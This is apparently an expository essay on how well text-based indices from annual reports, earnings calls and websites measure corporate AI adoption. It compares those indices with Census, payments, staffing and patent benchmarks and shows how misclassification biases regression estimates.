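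The most direct way to remove boilerplate is to delete wording that many companies share, but the result depends on the threshold. Dyer and colleagues treated a four-word phrase as standard if it appeared in at least 75 percent of reports. Only 51 percent of 10-Ks for 2024 mentioned AI, so no phrase containing an AI term could have met that test, even if every company that mentioned AI had used it. The Japanese study used a threshold of 30 percent for sequences of eight word units. For AI, it would make more sense to calculate the share among reports that mention AI. A search for exact matches will still miss boilerplate if a lawyer changes a few words for each client or asks a chatbot to do so.

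The last test is to look for breaks at the dates of new rules. A jump in the first reporting season after a rule, among companies that it covers and not among others, is good evidence that the rule caused it, as with the topics that Dyer and colleagues studied. The 2020 changes to Regulation S-K can't explain the growth in the American AI series, because they took effect that November and almost all of the reports in the series came later. The SEC's cybersecurity rules are harder to dismiss. The SEC adopted them in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, and the share of companies mentioning AI rose from 19 percent for 2022 to 35 percent for 2023. Either event could have caused a break at that date. The new cybersecurity section itself can account for little of the AI text, because so few mentions fall outside the business description and the risk factors, but companies may have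 revised their risk factors at the same time.

AI risk warnings rose by a similar amount in the UK and the US. Most UK reports cover the year before publication, so those published in 2021 and 2025 correspond roughly to American reports for 2020 and 2024. The share that mentioned AI as a risk went from 4.2 to 41.2 percent in the UK and from 4 to 43 percent in the US. The methods differ, and the closeness of the figures is partly luck. Even so, companies that answer to different regulators began warning about AI at about the same time and to about the same extent, so an American rule is unlikely to be the main cause. The comparison can't rule out causes the two countries shared, such as the excitement over ChatGPT, the European Union's AI Act, international law firms and a real increase in the use of AI.

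## Comparing text indices with data on adoption

Tests that keep the word list fixed or leave out the risk factors only compare company texts with each other. To find out whether an index follows the use of AI, a researcher has to compare it with data that companies did not write for investors. Common benchmarks are survey answers, payments for AI products, employees' jobs and skills, and patents. Each benchmark covers a different part of adoption and has its own errors, so when it disagrees with an index, the benchmark may be wrong.

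### What the Census survey asks

The Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 businesses, a sixth of the sample, every two weeks. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, points out that a business could use AI to write marketing material or organize its accounts and still truthfully answer no.

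The last figure under that wording, from October 2025, was 10 percent. The first after the Bureau widened the question to any business function was 17.3 percent. According to Yu and colleagues, the old series had gained 4.0 points in the year to October 2025, or a third of a point a month. Unless use suddenly took off that autumn, real growth accounts for less than one point of the 7.3-point jump and the new wording for the rest.

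The new series has kept rising. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the rate between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to early May 2026, including 19.8 percent in late April. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table by a healthcare AI consultancy, shows 24.6 percent for the two weeks to October 4, 2026. The rate had risen 7.3 points in eleven months, the same increase that the change of wording had produced immediately. The latest figure, for the two weeks to November 1, is 25.0 percent.

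That figure comes from yet another wording of the question. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, reports that after an executive order the Bureau began asking on October 19 about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that the older name was artificial intelligence. The national rate went from 24.6 to 24.2 and then to 25.0 percent, so the new name caused no obvious break. In health care the rate fell from 27.6 to 24.6 percent, but early in 2026 it had also dropped three points and recovered within a month, with no change to the question. If companies adopt the new name in their filings, a fixed dictionary of AI terms will miss some mentions, and adding "SI" would also match references to the International System of Units.

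Sector and size figures vary a lot from one survey to the next. In September 2025 the asset manager Apollo published a chart, based on the survey, showing that AI use at companies with 250 or more employees had fallen from about 14 to 12 percent. A text index that kept rising that summer would have looked wrong compared with the chart. Willison redrew the chart a year later, and under the broader question AI use in the same group had risen from around 30 percent in February 2026 to 40.7 percent in October.

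Businesses seem to answer the survey consistently. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), around 9 percent of firms at the beginning of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and the actual rate at the end of June was in line with that. This is some evidence that respondents know what their own firms are doing, but it can't show that the old question covered the right uses.

Anyone checking an index built from filings also has to choose which businesses to compare it with. Bonney and colleagues found that 18 percent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that these firms accounted for 32 percent of employment. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the rate was 50 to 60 percent. The national rate is therefore far too low a benchmark for companies that file 10-Ks, and even most firms with 250 or more employees are much smaller than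 those in the S&P 500.

### Payments, staff and patents

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and a bill-payment service, measures AI adoption from what its customers buy. Ramp counts a business as an adopter in any month it pays for an AI product or service, which Ramp identifies from merchant names and the lines on receipts and bills. Of more than 85,000 businesses, 55.9 percent were adopters in September 2026. The October figure is 56.8 percent.

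Payment data would count a business as an adopter if it bought one AI subscription for one person. The median business that pays for AI spends $15.70 per employee per month. A business that pays for a licence nobody uses would also count, although it has not adopted anything. The data omit free tools and accounts that employees pay for themselves, so they can understate adoption too.

In Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, the company's economist recalls arguing for nearly a year that the official figures were too low. Ramp (2025) had complained that the old question forced respondents to draw an arbitrary line, since it was unclear whether a sales chatbot or a coding assistant helped produce goods or services. The Bureau's rewording supports this complaint, but it narrowed the gap only slightly. Ramp's rate in September 2025 was 43.8 percent, about 34 points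 above the last figure under the old question. In March 2026, according to Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026), Ramp's rate was 50.4 percent and the Bureau's was 18.9 percent, still more than 31 points apart. Ramp concedes that its customers may be more likely to buy AI than other businesses, which probably explains a large part of the remaining gap.

The two sources differ on industries as well as levels. In the Census survey period ending October 4, health care was above the national rate, at 27.6 percent against 24.6 percent. Among Ramp's customers in September, it was well below the average, at 42.5 percent against 55.9 percent. The Census sector includes social assistance, such as child care, which may account for some of the difference. But a text index that matched one source on whether health care is above or below average would not match the other.

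JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI Use by Small Businesses* applies the payments method to 4.6 million firms from 2019 to 2025. It identifies more than 500 AI tools, using the most widely accepted definition of an AI service in each year. As with a dictionary revised every year, part of the measured growth may come from a longer list. The data exclude systems that a business builds for itself and AI features inside other software. Tarn Packaging, the invented box maker, bought its inspection cameras from a machinery supplier, so payments data would probably miss them.

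Data on staff show who builds or runs AI inside a company. Researchers count job advertisements that ask for AI skills, or résumés that describe AI work. Patents show what a company has invented. Because an office may take years to grant a patent, researchers usually date patents by application.

Two further surveys ask people other than the Census Bureau's respondents. Allen reports that about 41 percent of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025. In NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, 78 percent of US firms reported some current use when researchers asked senior executives. The resulting spread is enormous, although all of these figures come from a period of about five months:

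| Whose use | What counts | When | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses, old Census wording | AI in producing goods or services, last two weeks | October 2025 | 10% |
| US businesses, new Census wording | AI in any business function, last two weeks | November 2025 | 17.3% |
| The same, weighted by employment | AI in any business function | November 2025–January 2026 | 32% |
| Individuals | Generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |
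| Ramp's customers | Any payment for AI in the month | September 2025 | 43.8% |
| US firms, according to executives | Any current use | November 2025–January 2026 | 78% |

The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the gap between surveys of workers and surveys of firms mostly to measurement, after considering whether workers are hiding their AI use from employers or firms are in denial about it. A researcher who finds that 40 percent of companies describe AI in use could therefore call a text index too high, too low or about right, depending on the benchmark.

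### A score for each S&P 500 company

Yu and colleagues, mostly at the research group MIT FutureTech, checked their grades of S&P 500 companies against two of these benchmarks. A 10-K can approach a million tokens, and a language model given the whole text may lose track of the scattered remarks about AI. So the researchers first extracted every paragraph with at least one term from their AI list. They then gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini only those paragraphs and the five-level rubric, and told it to respond with a single number. This yielded 4,463 scores, one for each company and year.

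| Score | Label | What the rubric requires | Share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No mention | No evidence of current adoption | 18% |
| 2 | Exploration | Exploring AI, building capacity for it, or early use in limited areas | about 15% |
| 3 | Pilot | AI integrated into specific products or processes, with no emphasis on financial results | about 46% |
| 4 | Used in production | Production-level use, with explicit expectations of savings or revenue | 10% |
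| 5 | Deep integration | AI at the core of strategy and financial performance | 11% |

The shares at levels 2 and 3 are approximate, worked out from the study's percentages by industry.

The share of companies at levels 4 and 5 rose from 5 percent in 2022 to 21 percent in 2025. Technology companies account for about two-thirds of those at level 5.

The label for level 1, "no mention", is misleading because the rubric also puts references to competitors, to the industry, and to AI as a risk or a future necessity at this level. In 2025, 55 percent of energy companies and 48 percent of utilities were at level 1, but many of them probably wrote about AI, given how common AI risk factors have become.

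The label "pilot" for level 3 is more misleading, because the rubric describes that level as AI already integrated into products or processes. Fiserv, for example, got a 3 for describing AI it currently uses. Nearly 85 percent of banks are at level 3, and only 8 percent are higher. If adoption means actual use, most of these companies are adopters, and the 2025 adoption rate is about 67 percent instead of 21 percent. Since a 4 depends on writing about expected savings or revenue, some of the growth since 2022 may come from companies that already used AI and began telling investors about the financial gains they expected.

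Yu and colleagues read the scores and found them largely consistent with common expectations. For example, since 2023 all of the "Magnificent Seven", the largest US technology companies, have scored 5 except Apple, which many people regard as behind on AI. This check is weak because the scores and the expectations may rest on the same publicity. GPT-5-mini may also have learned from news and commentary which companies are known for AI, so a famous company's name in a paragraph could have raised the score. Scoring the paragraphs again with company names deleted would show how much the names affect the scores.

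To validate the scores formally, Yu and colleagues averaged them within each industry and compared the averages with the share of businesses that reported using AI in 2023 and 2024 in the Census survey, under its old wording. In the information sector, about 18 percent of businesses reported using AI, and the average score was around 3.3. Across all industries, the correlation was 0.76. The correlation with Ramp's adoption rates by sector was 0.72 for 2023, 0.82 for 2024 and 0.87 for 2025. Yu and colleagues warn that neither comparison is like for like, because the Census survey covers businesses of every size and Ramp's customers tend to be small.

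### What an industry correlation leaves open

The high correlation of 0.87 shows that industries that write more about using AI also tend to buy more of it. But a correlation doesn't change if every value of one measure is doubled or raised by 20 points, so it can't be used to decide whether 21 or 67 percent is the better estimate of adoption. The same index correlates strongly with both the Census rates and Ramp's, though one set of rates is more than twice the other.

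Averaging the scores also loses information. Banks average about 2.9 because almost all of them scored 3, but an industry in which half the companies scored 1 and half scored 5 would have nearly the same average, 3.0.

There are also few industries to compare. With 15 industries, for instance, a measured correlation of 0.76 would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.4 to 0.9. Technology and information companies lead both the scores and the benchmarks, and one or two industries far ahead of the rest can produce a high correlation almost by themselves. The correlation may have risen from 0.72 to 0.87 because the filings became more informative, or because industries drew further apart in their use of AI, which would make the same amount of error lower the correlation less.

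The most serious gap is between industries and companies. Suppose that four industries have 100 companies each, and that an index flags some of them as users of AI:

| Industry | Companies that use AI | Companies flagged | Users flagged | Non-users flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 60 | 60 | 36 of 60 (60%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Banking | 40 | 40 | 16 of 40 (40%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| Retail | 20 | 20 | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
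| Mining | 10 | 10 | 1 of 10 (10%) | 9 of 90 (10%) |

In every industry, the number of companies flagged equals the number of users, so the correlation between industries is 1.0 and the levels also match. But within each industry, the index flags users and non-users at the same rate. Choosing companies at random, 60 from software, 40 from banking and so on, would have identified users just as well.

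Pooling all 400 companies partly hides the problem. The index flags 130 companies, of which 57 are users, a precision of 44 percent. Only 32.5 percent of all the companies are users, so the index looks better than chance, but the whole advantage comes from picking up a company's industry, which is already available from stock exchange listings.

This pattern could easily arise in real filings. Lawyers who advise software companies may add AI passages to every client's report, and analysts may ask every software executive about AI. How much a company writes about AI would then depend on its industry and hardly at all on its own use of AI. Such an index would still be useful for ranking industries, but not for picking stocks or testing whether companies that adopt AI go on to outperform their competitors.

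Yu and colleagues' scores are unlikely to be that bad, because their method looks for statements about each company's own AI. But their validation would give much the same result even if they were. A stricter test would compare companies within one industry, but that would require benchmark data on named companies, which the Census Bureau does not publish.

### Talk and hiring

Résumés allow a comparison company by company. Li (2025), in *AI Washing*, compared what 721 US public companies said about AI on earnings calls between 2016 and mid-2024 with the AI staff they employed. The sample excludes information and technology companies because Li wanted firms that use AI in their business rather than sell it. It also excludes companies with fewer than 100 employees in the résumé data and companies that never discussed AI on a call.

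Li calls the two quantities AI talk and AI walk. To measure talk, he trained a word embedding model on each year's calls and took the 100 terms closest to "AI". He searched only the executives' prepared remarks, leaving out the answers to analysts. ChatGPT then answered questions about each passage, and Li kept a passage only if the company was investing in AI now, was not outsourcing the work or sharing it with another company, and needed employees with AI skills for it. The measures are

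talk = 100 × (sum over terms of similarity to "AI" × number of occurrences) ÷ total words

walk = 100 × (current positions with an AI term in their description) ÷ (all positions with a description in the previous quarter)

When Li compared companies with one another, past talk about AI strongly predicted later AI staffing. This agrees with Cao and colleagues' finding that companies with more AI staff were more likely to discuss AI in their 10-Ks. Li then added firm fixed effects, which subtract each company's own average and so compare a company only with itself at other times. If a hospital chain always talks a lot about AI and always employs many AI specialists, while a grocer does neither, the first comparison finds a link between talk and staff. The second tests whether the hospital chain employs more specialists than usual after talking about AI more than usual.

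With firm fixed effects, a company's talk about AI over the previous eight quarters had no significant association with its share of AI staff. Li concludes that much of the link between AI talk and AI staffing across companies came from lasting traits such as size, age and research spending, and he treats it as spurious.

That is the right way to treat it if the question is whether companies follow their words with hiring, but it is a little harsh for someone building an adoption index. If companies with a lot of AI staff are persistently the ones that talk about AI, then talk does help to identify them, whatever the reason. But Li's result does undermine using changes in talk to date adoption. A jump in one company's AI passages between 2022 and 2024 is poor evidence that it began using AI in those years, at least if adoption is measured by AI staff.

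Before 2019, AI talk predicted later AI staff, but the relationship weakened considerably afterwards. Soto's count of buzzwords on earnings calls was likewise positively related to later growth in company value only in the earlier years. Chief executives have more reason to impress investors when their wealth depends on the share price. After the release of ChatGPT, companies where this dependence was strongest raised their AI talk by about 0.9 standard deviations relative to those where it was weakest, while their AI staff hardly changed by comparison.

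Li used AI patents from a US Patent and Trademark Office dataset, dated by application, to check which measure was more substantial. Companies with more AI staff later filed more AI patents, and those patents were worth more and drew more citations. The relationship held for up to eight quarters. Talk about AI had a small negative association with the number, value and citations of AI patents.

### The reply from companies that buy AI

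A company that buys its AI may need no AI staff. Tarn needed none to run cameras that came with trained software. Yu and colleagues suggest that most firms mainly consume AI services through cloud platforms, which would explain why higher scores are not associated with higher capital spending in their data. If that is right, a company that talks about AI but then hires few AI staff may have found a supplier rather than been boasting.

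This reply is weaker than it sounds against Li's own result, because his talk measure already drops passages about outsourcing or collaboration and keeps only those in which the work requires AI skills from employees. A company that told investors about a supplier's system would get no talk score for it. The reply would hold only if companies presented bought systems as their own, or if ChatGPT often missed the supplier. Both could have become more common since 2023, because a firm's existing programmers can build what it calls a proprietary assistant on another company's language model.

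The reply is much stronger against using AI staff to judge text indices in general. An adoption index should include bought systems, but one that did would score worse on this test for every company like Tarn. Patents also miss bought systems, so Li's finding that staff predict patents shows that both track the development of AI inside a company. It does little to establish whether either one tracks use.

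The résumé measure also depends on word choice, because it counts a position as AI-related if the description contains one of that year's AI terms, which come from the earnings calls. Employees have their own reasons to use fashionable terms when they describe their jobs. An analyst who renamed his statistical work "machine learning" would have raised his employer's score on this measure without gaining any new skills.

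Staffing data are perhaps best used as a second piece of evidence, since they can't settle whether a company uses AI. *AI Disclosure Dynamics in Large Global Corporations* (Galani, Rotaru and Dumitru, 2026) cites work by Barrios and colleagues, who found that AI disclosures were more informative when the company also employed people with AI skills. A company that mentions AI and employs such people is very probably using it. A company that only mentions AI could be buying it from others or exaggerating, and staffing data can't distinguish between the two.

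### Comparisons company by company

Researchers check text indices against human readers more often than against outside data, though this is a narrower test. Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, had a language model classify sentences from 340,361 earnings calls around the world. On 500 sentences labelled by hand, the model agreed with the label 87.2 percent of the time, and most of the disagreements were near the borderline. By their measure, about 86 percent of Chinese listed companies and 43 percent of American ones were sustained adopters by the end of 2025. Agreement with human labels can't establish whether Chinese companies use AI twice as often or just mention it twice as often on calls. Rice and Guerrini themselves note that disclosure is not adoption.

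A study can also define adoption in a way that excludes undisclosed use. In *Detecting AI adoption at scale* (2025), Pastor-Merino, Martínez-Barbero and Domenech searched the websites of 118,605 Spanish firms in 2023 and 2025. They define adoption as integrating an AI tool into at least one core workflow and communicating this externally. Under that definition, leaving out a firm that uses AI but doesn't disclose it is not an error. They acknowledge that websites may exaggerate what a firm can do or omit its internal systems, and that some firms update their sites much less often than others.

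Their review of earlier work describes a better approach. Kinne and Lenz (2021) trained a neural network to predict German firms' existing answers to an innovation survey from the firms' websites. It identified firms with new products better than fixed word lists did. A Dutch study also trained a text model on survey data. Both studies concern innovation in general, not AI use, but they show that researchers can link survey answers to company texts firm by firm.

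Researchers working inside the Census Bureau could do the same with its survey, because the Bureau holds the confidential answers of named businesses. Suppose 3,000 listed companies are in the sample and one in ten responds. The researchers would then have 300 companies with both an answer and a 10-K. If 120 of them said they used AI and the index had flagged 72 of these, its recall would be 60 percent, plus or minus about 9 points. The share of the other 180 that the index had flagged would be its false-positive rate. Companies that respond may differ from those that don't, and the person who fills in the form at a large company won't know about every system. Still, this comparison would estimate both error rates directly, which a correlation across industries can't do.

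The published comparisons have not gone that far. Yu and colleagues had only industry-level figures. *What Corporate AI Text Measures* compared its indicator with Census and patent data and found that agreement depended on the benchmark and on how the researchers combined the observations.

Indices built from contracts have had even less testing. Altindag and colleagues compared industries and places, and Adelson and Nyarko sorted and described the contracts. Neither study checked the terms in a company's contracts against a record of the technology the company uses. The federal purchasing codes do not record technology.

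A company-level test for contracts would also be harder to design than one for annual reports, because the party that files a contract may not be the one that runs the software. Researchers would have to read each contract, decide which party uses the system, and look up that party's survey answers or payments. The party names in the Material Contracts Corpus would help with the look-up, but many suppliers and customers are private companies. Some would be in the Census sample or use a payments firm such as Ramp, and the test would have to begin with those.

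## What errors in an index do to economic estimates

Many researchers who build a text index then use it as a measure of adoption in a regression, which estimates how an outcome such as profit differs between companies that use AI and otherwise similar companies that don't. Even if the index flags the right number of companies as AI users, this estimate can be wrong if some of them are the wrong companies.

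### Errors that shrink an effect

Take 1,000 companies, of which 200 use AI. Suppose that AI adds 4 points to a company's profit margin, so users earn 10 percent of sales and the others earn 6 percent. An index with a recall of 60 percent and a false-positive rate of 10 percent sorts them like this:

| | Use AI | Don't use AI | Total | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 80 | 200 | 8.4% |
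| Not flagged | 80 | 720 | 800 | 6.4% |

The measured share is 20 percent, which is exactly right. But only 60 percent of the flagged companies use AI, and 10 percent of the unflagged ones use it too, so each average mixes users and non-users:

flagged: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4

not flagged: 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4

The regression compares the two averages and finds an effect of 2 points, half the true one. Economists call this shrinkage attenuation. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, restates a rule that goes back to Aigner's work in 1973:

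estimated effect = true effect × (1 − share of flagged companies that don't use AI − share of unflagged companies that do)

Here that is 4 × (1 − 0.4 − 0.1) = 2.

The shrinkage can change over time even if AI's effect does not. If AI warnings become standard in risk factors, as in the earlier example, and raise the false-positive rate to 30 percent, the index flags 360 companies. A third of those use AI, as do 12.5 percent of the unflagged companies. The estimated effect falls to 4 × (1 − 0.667 − 0.125), or about 0.8 points. A researcher comparing the two periods could conclude that AI's effect had fallen by more than half, when only the drafting of annual reports had changed.

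A larger sample doesn't remove the bias that errors in an index cause. *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning* (Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues, 2024) shows that the usual confidence intervals have about the right width but the wrong centre. Suppose the true effect is 4 but the errors lead to an estimate of 2. With 1,000 companies, the confidence interval might run from −0.4 to 4.4, which includes the true effect. With 10,000 companies, it would run from about 1.3 to 2.7, which excludes it.

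Counts have a further source of shrinkage, because a short text gives only a rough idea of how much a company writes about AI. Battaglia and colleagues work this out for an index of economic policy uncertainty made from newspaper articles. If every document has C sentences, their formula becomes

share of the effect that survives = V ÷ (V + A ÷ C)

where V is the variance across companies of the true rate of AI sentences, and A is the average of rate × (1 − rate). Suppose that companies devote 0.5 percent of their sentences to AI on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. In reports of 2,000 sentences, about 91 percent of the effect survives. In a section of 200 sentences, only about half does. Counting only management's discussion gets rid of the risk factors, but it leaves less text to measure. This loss comes on top of any difference between writing about AI and using it.

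### Errors related to the outcome

The attenuation rule assumes that the index's errors are unrelated to the outcome. The users the index misses must earn the same on average as those it finds, and the non-users it wrongly flags must earn the same on average as other non-users. If that holds, an estimate is too close to zero but has the right sign.

Now suppose that AI has no effect on profit. Half of the 1,000 companies are large and earn 10 percent, the other half are small and earn 6 percent, and each half has 100 users. Large companies have more analysts and lawyers, so they mention AI more. Among large companies, the index flags 80 of the 100 users and 80 of the 400 non-users. Among small companies, it flags 40 of the 100 users and none of the 400 non-users. Overall recall is still 60 percent and the false-positive rate is still 10 percent.

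The flagged group now has 160 large and 40 small companies, with an average margin of 9.2 percent. The unflagged group has 340 large and 460 small ones, with an average of 7.7 percent. The regression gives AI credit for 1.5 points of margin that come from size. If AI does have an effect, the regression finds 1.5 points plus half of it:

| True effect of AI | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| −2 | +0.5 |
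| 0 | +1.5 |
| +1 | +2.0 |
| +3 | +3.0 |

Indexes with the same recall and false-positive rate can produce estimates that have the wrong sign, are twice the true size, or are correct by chance.

Controlling for size would remove the 1.5 points in this example. Real companies also differ in ways that are harder to measure, such as how closely investors watch them or how well they expect to do. The link Cao and colleagues found between high valuations and AI disclosure is one sign of this. Their research summary, *What Firms Disclose About Their Use of AI* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), adds that companies that disclosed AI later had faster growth in sales and employment, and more volatile share prices. AI may have helped them grow, but a company about to expand also has more new projects to tell investors about, so disclosure and growth would probably be linked even if AI did nothing for sales.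 Li found that companies that discussed AI on earnings calls at some point between 2016 and 2024 already had higher sales and more cash at the start of 2016.

Related errors can also hide part of an effect. Farahat used a language model's labels to identify remote jobs among 35,618 LinkedIn postings and estimated how much more those jobs paid. The estimated premium was about 9 percent with the original labels and about 15 percent after correction. The false-positive rate was low, so the labels would have passed a check of precision. But the model missed 55 percent of the remote jobs, and those paid about 8 percent more than the ones it found. The missed postings tended to have long descriptions that mentioned remote work only once, and better-paid jobs have longer descriptions. In 200 repeated samples of the data, the usual 95 percent interval never contained the true coefficient. A word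 search for AI could similarly miss profitable users that keep their models secret.

### The bank study

*The Innovation Tax* studies US banks using a keyword rule that counts even "digital transformation" as generative AI. It reports two estimates of the effect on return on equity, a bank's profit as a percentage of its shareholders' capital. A regression on data from 2018 to 2025 gives a gain of 0.42 percentage points. The other method compares banks that first mentioned a keyword in 2023 with a weighted average of banks that never did, with the weights chosen so that the two groups had similar profits beforehand. It gives a loss of 4.28 percentage points, which the study interprets as the cost of installing AI.

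The study explains the difference by attributing the gain to strong banks being the ones that adopt AI, and says adoption then costs them money. That doesn't fit the regression, whose fixed effects for each bank already remove lasting differences between strong and weak banks. Both figures therefore describe changes within banks, yet they have opposite signs. The tables also list 24,270 observations in the regression but only 13,777 quarterly values of return on equity.

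The loss of 4.28 points comes from ten treated banks and 36 comparison banks, so one treated bank that matched only on "digital transformation" would make up a tenth of the treated group. Random errors are unlikely to be the main problem, though. If they had halved the estimate, as in the first example, the true loss would be 8.6 points, or about four-fifths of the average return on equity of 10.8 percent. It's hard to believe that early use of generative AI reduced profits that much.

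More likely, something else lowered profits at the banks that mentioned the terms. Several American regional banks failed in the spring of 2023, after rising interest rates cut the value of their bonds, and the pressure on other banks varied a lot. A bank that needed to cut costs had a good reason to tell investors about its digital plans. If the index measures attention, the finding is that banks with falling profits started to write about AI, and it can't be used to estimate what AI costs.

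The timing also looks wrong for an effect of adoption. According to the study, the treated and comparison banks should have similar results before the first mention, but the treated banks' return on equity was already 3.1 points lower in the quarter before it, and improved by 1.9 points in the quarter of the mention. The study suggests banks had been paying for AI in advance. If so, the first mention doesn't mark the start of adoption. If not, the earlier fall in profits had some other cause. The study also tested stricter definitions, including one that left out boilerplate risk disclosures, but reports only that the results were similar.

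### Log counts in Chinese annual reports

Many studies of Chinese listed companies measure the adoption of AI, or of "digital transformation", by the log count of related terms in annual reports. The word lists can be broad. *Research on supply chain resilience mechanism of AI-Enabled manufacturing enterprises* uses 37 terms, including "Automation" and "Robotics", so a factory that has had ordinary welding robots for twenty years scores as a user of AI. If the index measures attention, any correlation it has with resilience is a correlation between resilience and how much manufacturers write about their machinery.

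An index that doesn't accurately measure AI use can still be useful for forecasting. In *Forecasting financial distress in dynamic environments*, Rech, Musa and colleagues (2025) predicted which companies regulators would mark as financially troubled, using 33,097 company-years from 2007 to 2023. Adding log counts and AI patents to the usual accounting ratios improved the forecasts. They acknowledge that such measures may reflect incentives to disclose rather than capability. A lender can still use the forecasts, because a count that tends to be lower at troubled companies helps identify them whether or not they use AI. But the result would not show that AI keeps companies out of trouble.

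The problem is worse when the outcome depends on what companies write. *Artificial intelligence adoption and corporate ESG performance* studies ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) record. Raters get much of their information from company disclosures, so a company that reports diligently could score well on both AI and ESG without doing much about either. *Enterprise AI applications and stock price crash risk* studies the risk of sudden falls in share prices. Talk about AI can push a share price up, which leaves it further to fall. An index that measures attention to AI could therefore be related to crash risk even if AI itself had no effect on it.

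Other studies use the index as the outcome. *Energy infrastructure construction and enterprises' Artificial Intelligence development* estimates whether China's ultra-high-voltage power lines lead companies to do more with AI. If a yes-or-no index has random errors, the measured effect on adoption is the true effect multiplied by the difference between recall and the false-positive rate. With the rates in the first example, that is again half the true effect. The errors would not be random if local officials who promoted the power lines also encouraged companies to write about AI. The estimate would then be the project's effect on what companies write in their annual reports.

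Chinese researchers have criticized these measures. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Enterprise Digital Transformation*, point out that keyword counts ignore negation and forward-looking wording, so "we have not yet adopted" counts the same as "we have adopted". *企业数字化转型的测度难题* (roughly, "The problem of measuring corporate digital transformation") calls for academics to agree on a measure and uses a language model to build one from annual reports for 2006 to 2020. *Corporate digital transformation and rank and file employee satisfaction*, which found that employees were more satisfied at companies with higher keyword counts, lists the counts as a significant limitation.

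In *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, Wen and Guo (2026) find that their score for AI rhetoric did not predict companies' later investment, measured from patents, capitalized AI assets and the pay of technical staff. The gap between rhetoric and investment was wider at companies that had trouble raising money. They also cite research finding that about 30 percent of Chinese listed companies tailored their digital announcements to some degree to please their audience. An ordinary keyword count might predict investment better than their score, which is designed to pick out exaggeration because it multiplies keyword frequency by a model's rating of how exaggerated a company's investor slides are. But if companies short of money do write about AI more than they invest in it, then in a regression of borrowing costs on the log keyword count, the measurement error in the count would be correlated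 with borrowing costs.

### Auditing the index

*Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) argues that reporting precision and recall isn't enough, because it leaves the biased coefficient uncorrected. Correcting it requires auditing a random sample of both flagged and unflagged companies. The auditors should not know the outcome. In Farahat's study, the relationship between a reader's judgments of jobs and pay was about three times as steep when the reader could see the salaries, though the difference was not conclusive.

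A precise correction requires many audits. In the first example, auditing 100 flagged and 100 unflagged companies would find about 40 non-users among the flagged and 10 users among the unflagged. Sampling error alone would put the surviving share of the effect anywhere from 39 to 61 percent, so the corrected effect would be between 3.3 and 5.2 points. Halving that range would take about 800 audits.

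Adoption is also harder to audit than remote work. Farahat's readers could usually tell from a posting whether the job was remote. If Tarn Packaging, the invented box maker, leaves its inspection cameras out of its annual report, even a perfect reader won't find them, so the auditors would need survey answers, purchase records or interviews. An audit that only rereads the filings gives a better measure of what companies report, and the regression then estimates the effect of reporting adoption.

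### Correcting the coefficient

Correcting an average does not correct a regression, which depends on the labels of individual companies. Karasan's audit raised the estimated share of operational passages but did not fix those labels. If the errors are random, the researcher can divide the estimate by the share of the effect that remains, which turns 2 points back into 4. If the errors are related to the outcome, this division can make the estimate worse. In the example where AI has no effect, it raises the false estimate from 1.5 points to 3.

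Battaglia and colleagues propose a correction that needs only the false-positive rate from an audited sample, even one that is tiny compared with the full data. Farahat objects that such corrections assume that errors are unrelated to the outcome and that false positives are about as common as misses. The second assumption can fail badly: Karasan's model missed more than three times as many operational passages as it wrongly flagged.

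A safer method is to measure the bias directly. *Large Language Models* (2024) shows that the bias depends on how the labelling errors vary with the other variable in the regression, and that an audited sample can be used to remove it. In a simple version, the researcher runs the regression twice on the audited companies, once with the index and once with their true adoption. If the estimate is 2.2 points with the index and 4.1 with true adoption, the bias is −1.9, and a full-sample estimate of 2.0 is corrected to 3.9. This works even if the errors are related to the outcome. However, the researcher needs true adoption and the outcome for the same companies, and if the index is poor, the full sample adds little to the audited sample.

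### Using a second measure

A researcher with a second measure of adoption, such as payments for AI, can use it to predict the first and relate the outcome only to the predicted part. This is called an instrumental variable. It removes random noise from a continuous measure, but with a yes-or-no measure it overshoots. As *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels* (2026) notes, a wrong 1 must be a 0 and a wrong 0 must be a 1, so the errors always depend on the truth. The estimate becomes

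true effect ÷ (recall − false-positive rate) = 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8

in the first example. The ordinary regression gives 2 points, so together the two methods put the true effect between 2 and 8. This is a wide range, but an honest one if both measures have random errors that are independent of each other.

Measures with independent errors are hard to find. The same staff may write a company's website and its annual report, and résumés often contain the same fashionable words. Payment data are more independent of the text.

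Running the regression separately with each measure and checking whether the answers agree is easier. Li found that companies' share prices rose in the days around an earnings announcement when executives talked more about AI, but not when the company had more AI staff. A researcher with only the text would have concluded that adopting AI raises the share price almost at once. Combining the measures into one index removes this check. *Shift one's trouble to others* says that keyword frequency reflects "attention and disclosure intensity", then adds it to the share of research spending that goes to AI and calls the total adoption. If that total is related to an outcome, the total alone doesn't show which part is responsible.

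### Reporting several definitions

The power-line study finds a positive effect whether it uses the log count of AI terms, AI terms per 10,000 words, or only the terms in management's discussion. These checks rule out longer reports as the explanation and make boilerplate in other sections a less likely one. They take little extra work because the researcher already has the text. But all three measures count words that the same companies chose to write, so they would all show a positive effect even if the power lines had changed only how companies describe themselves.

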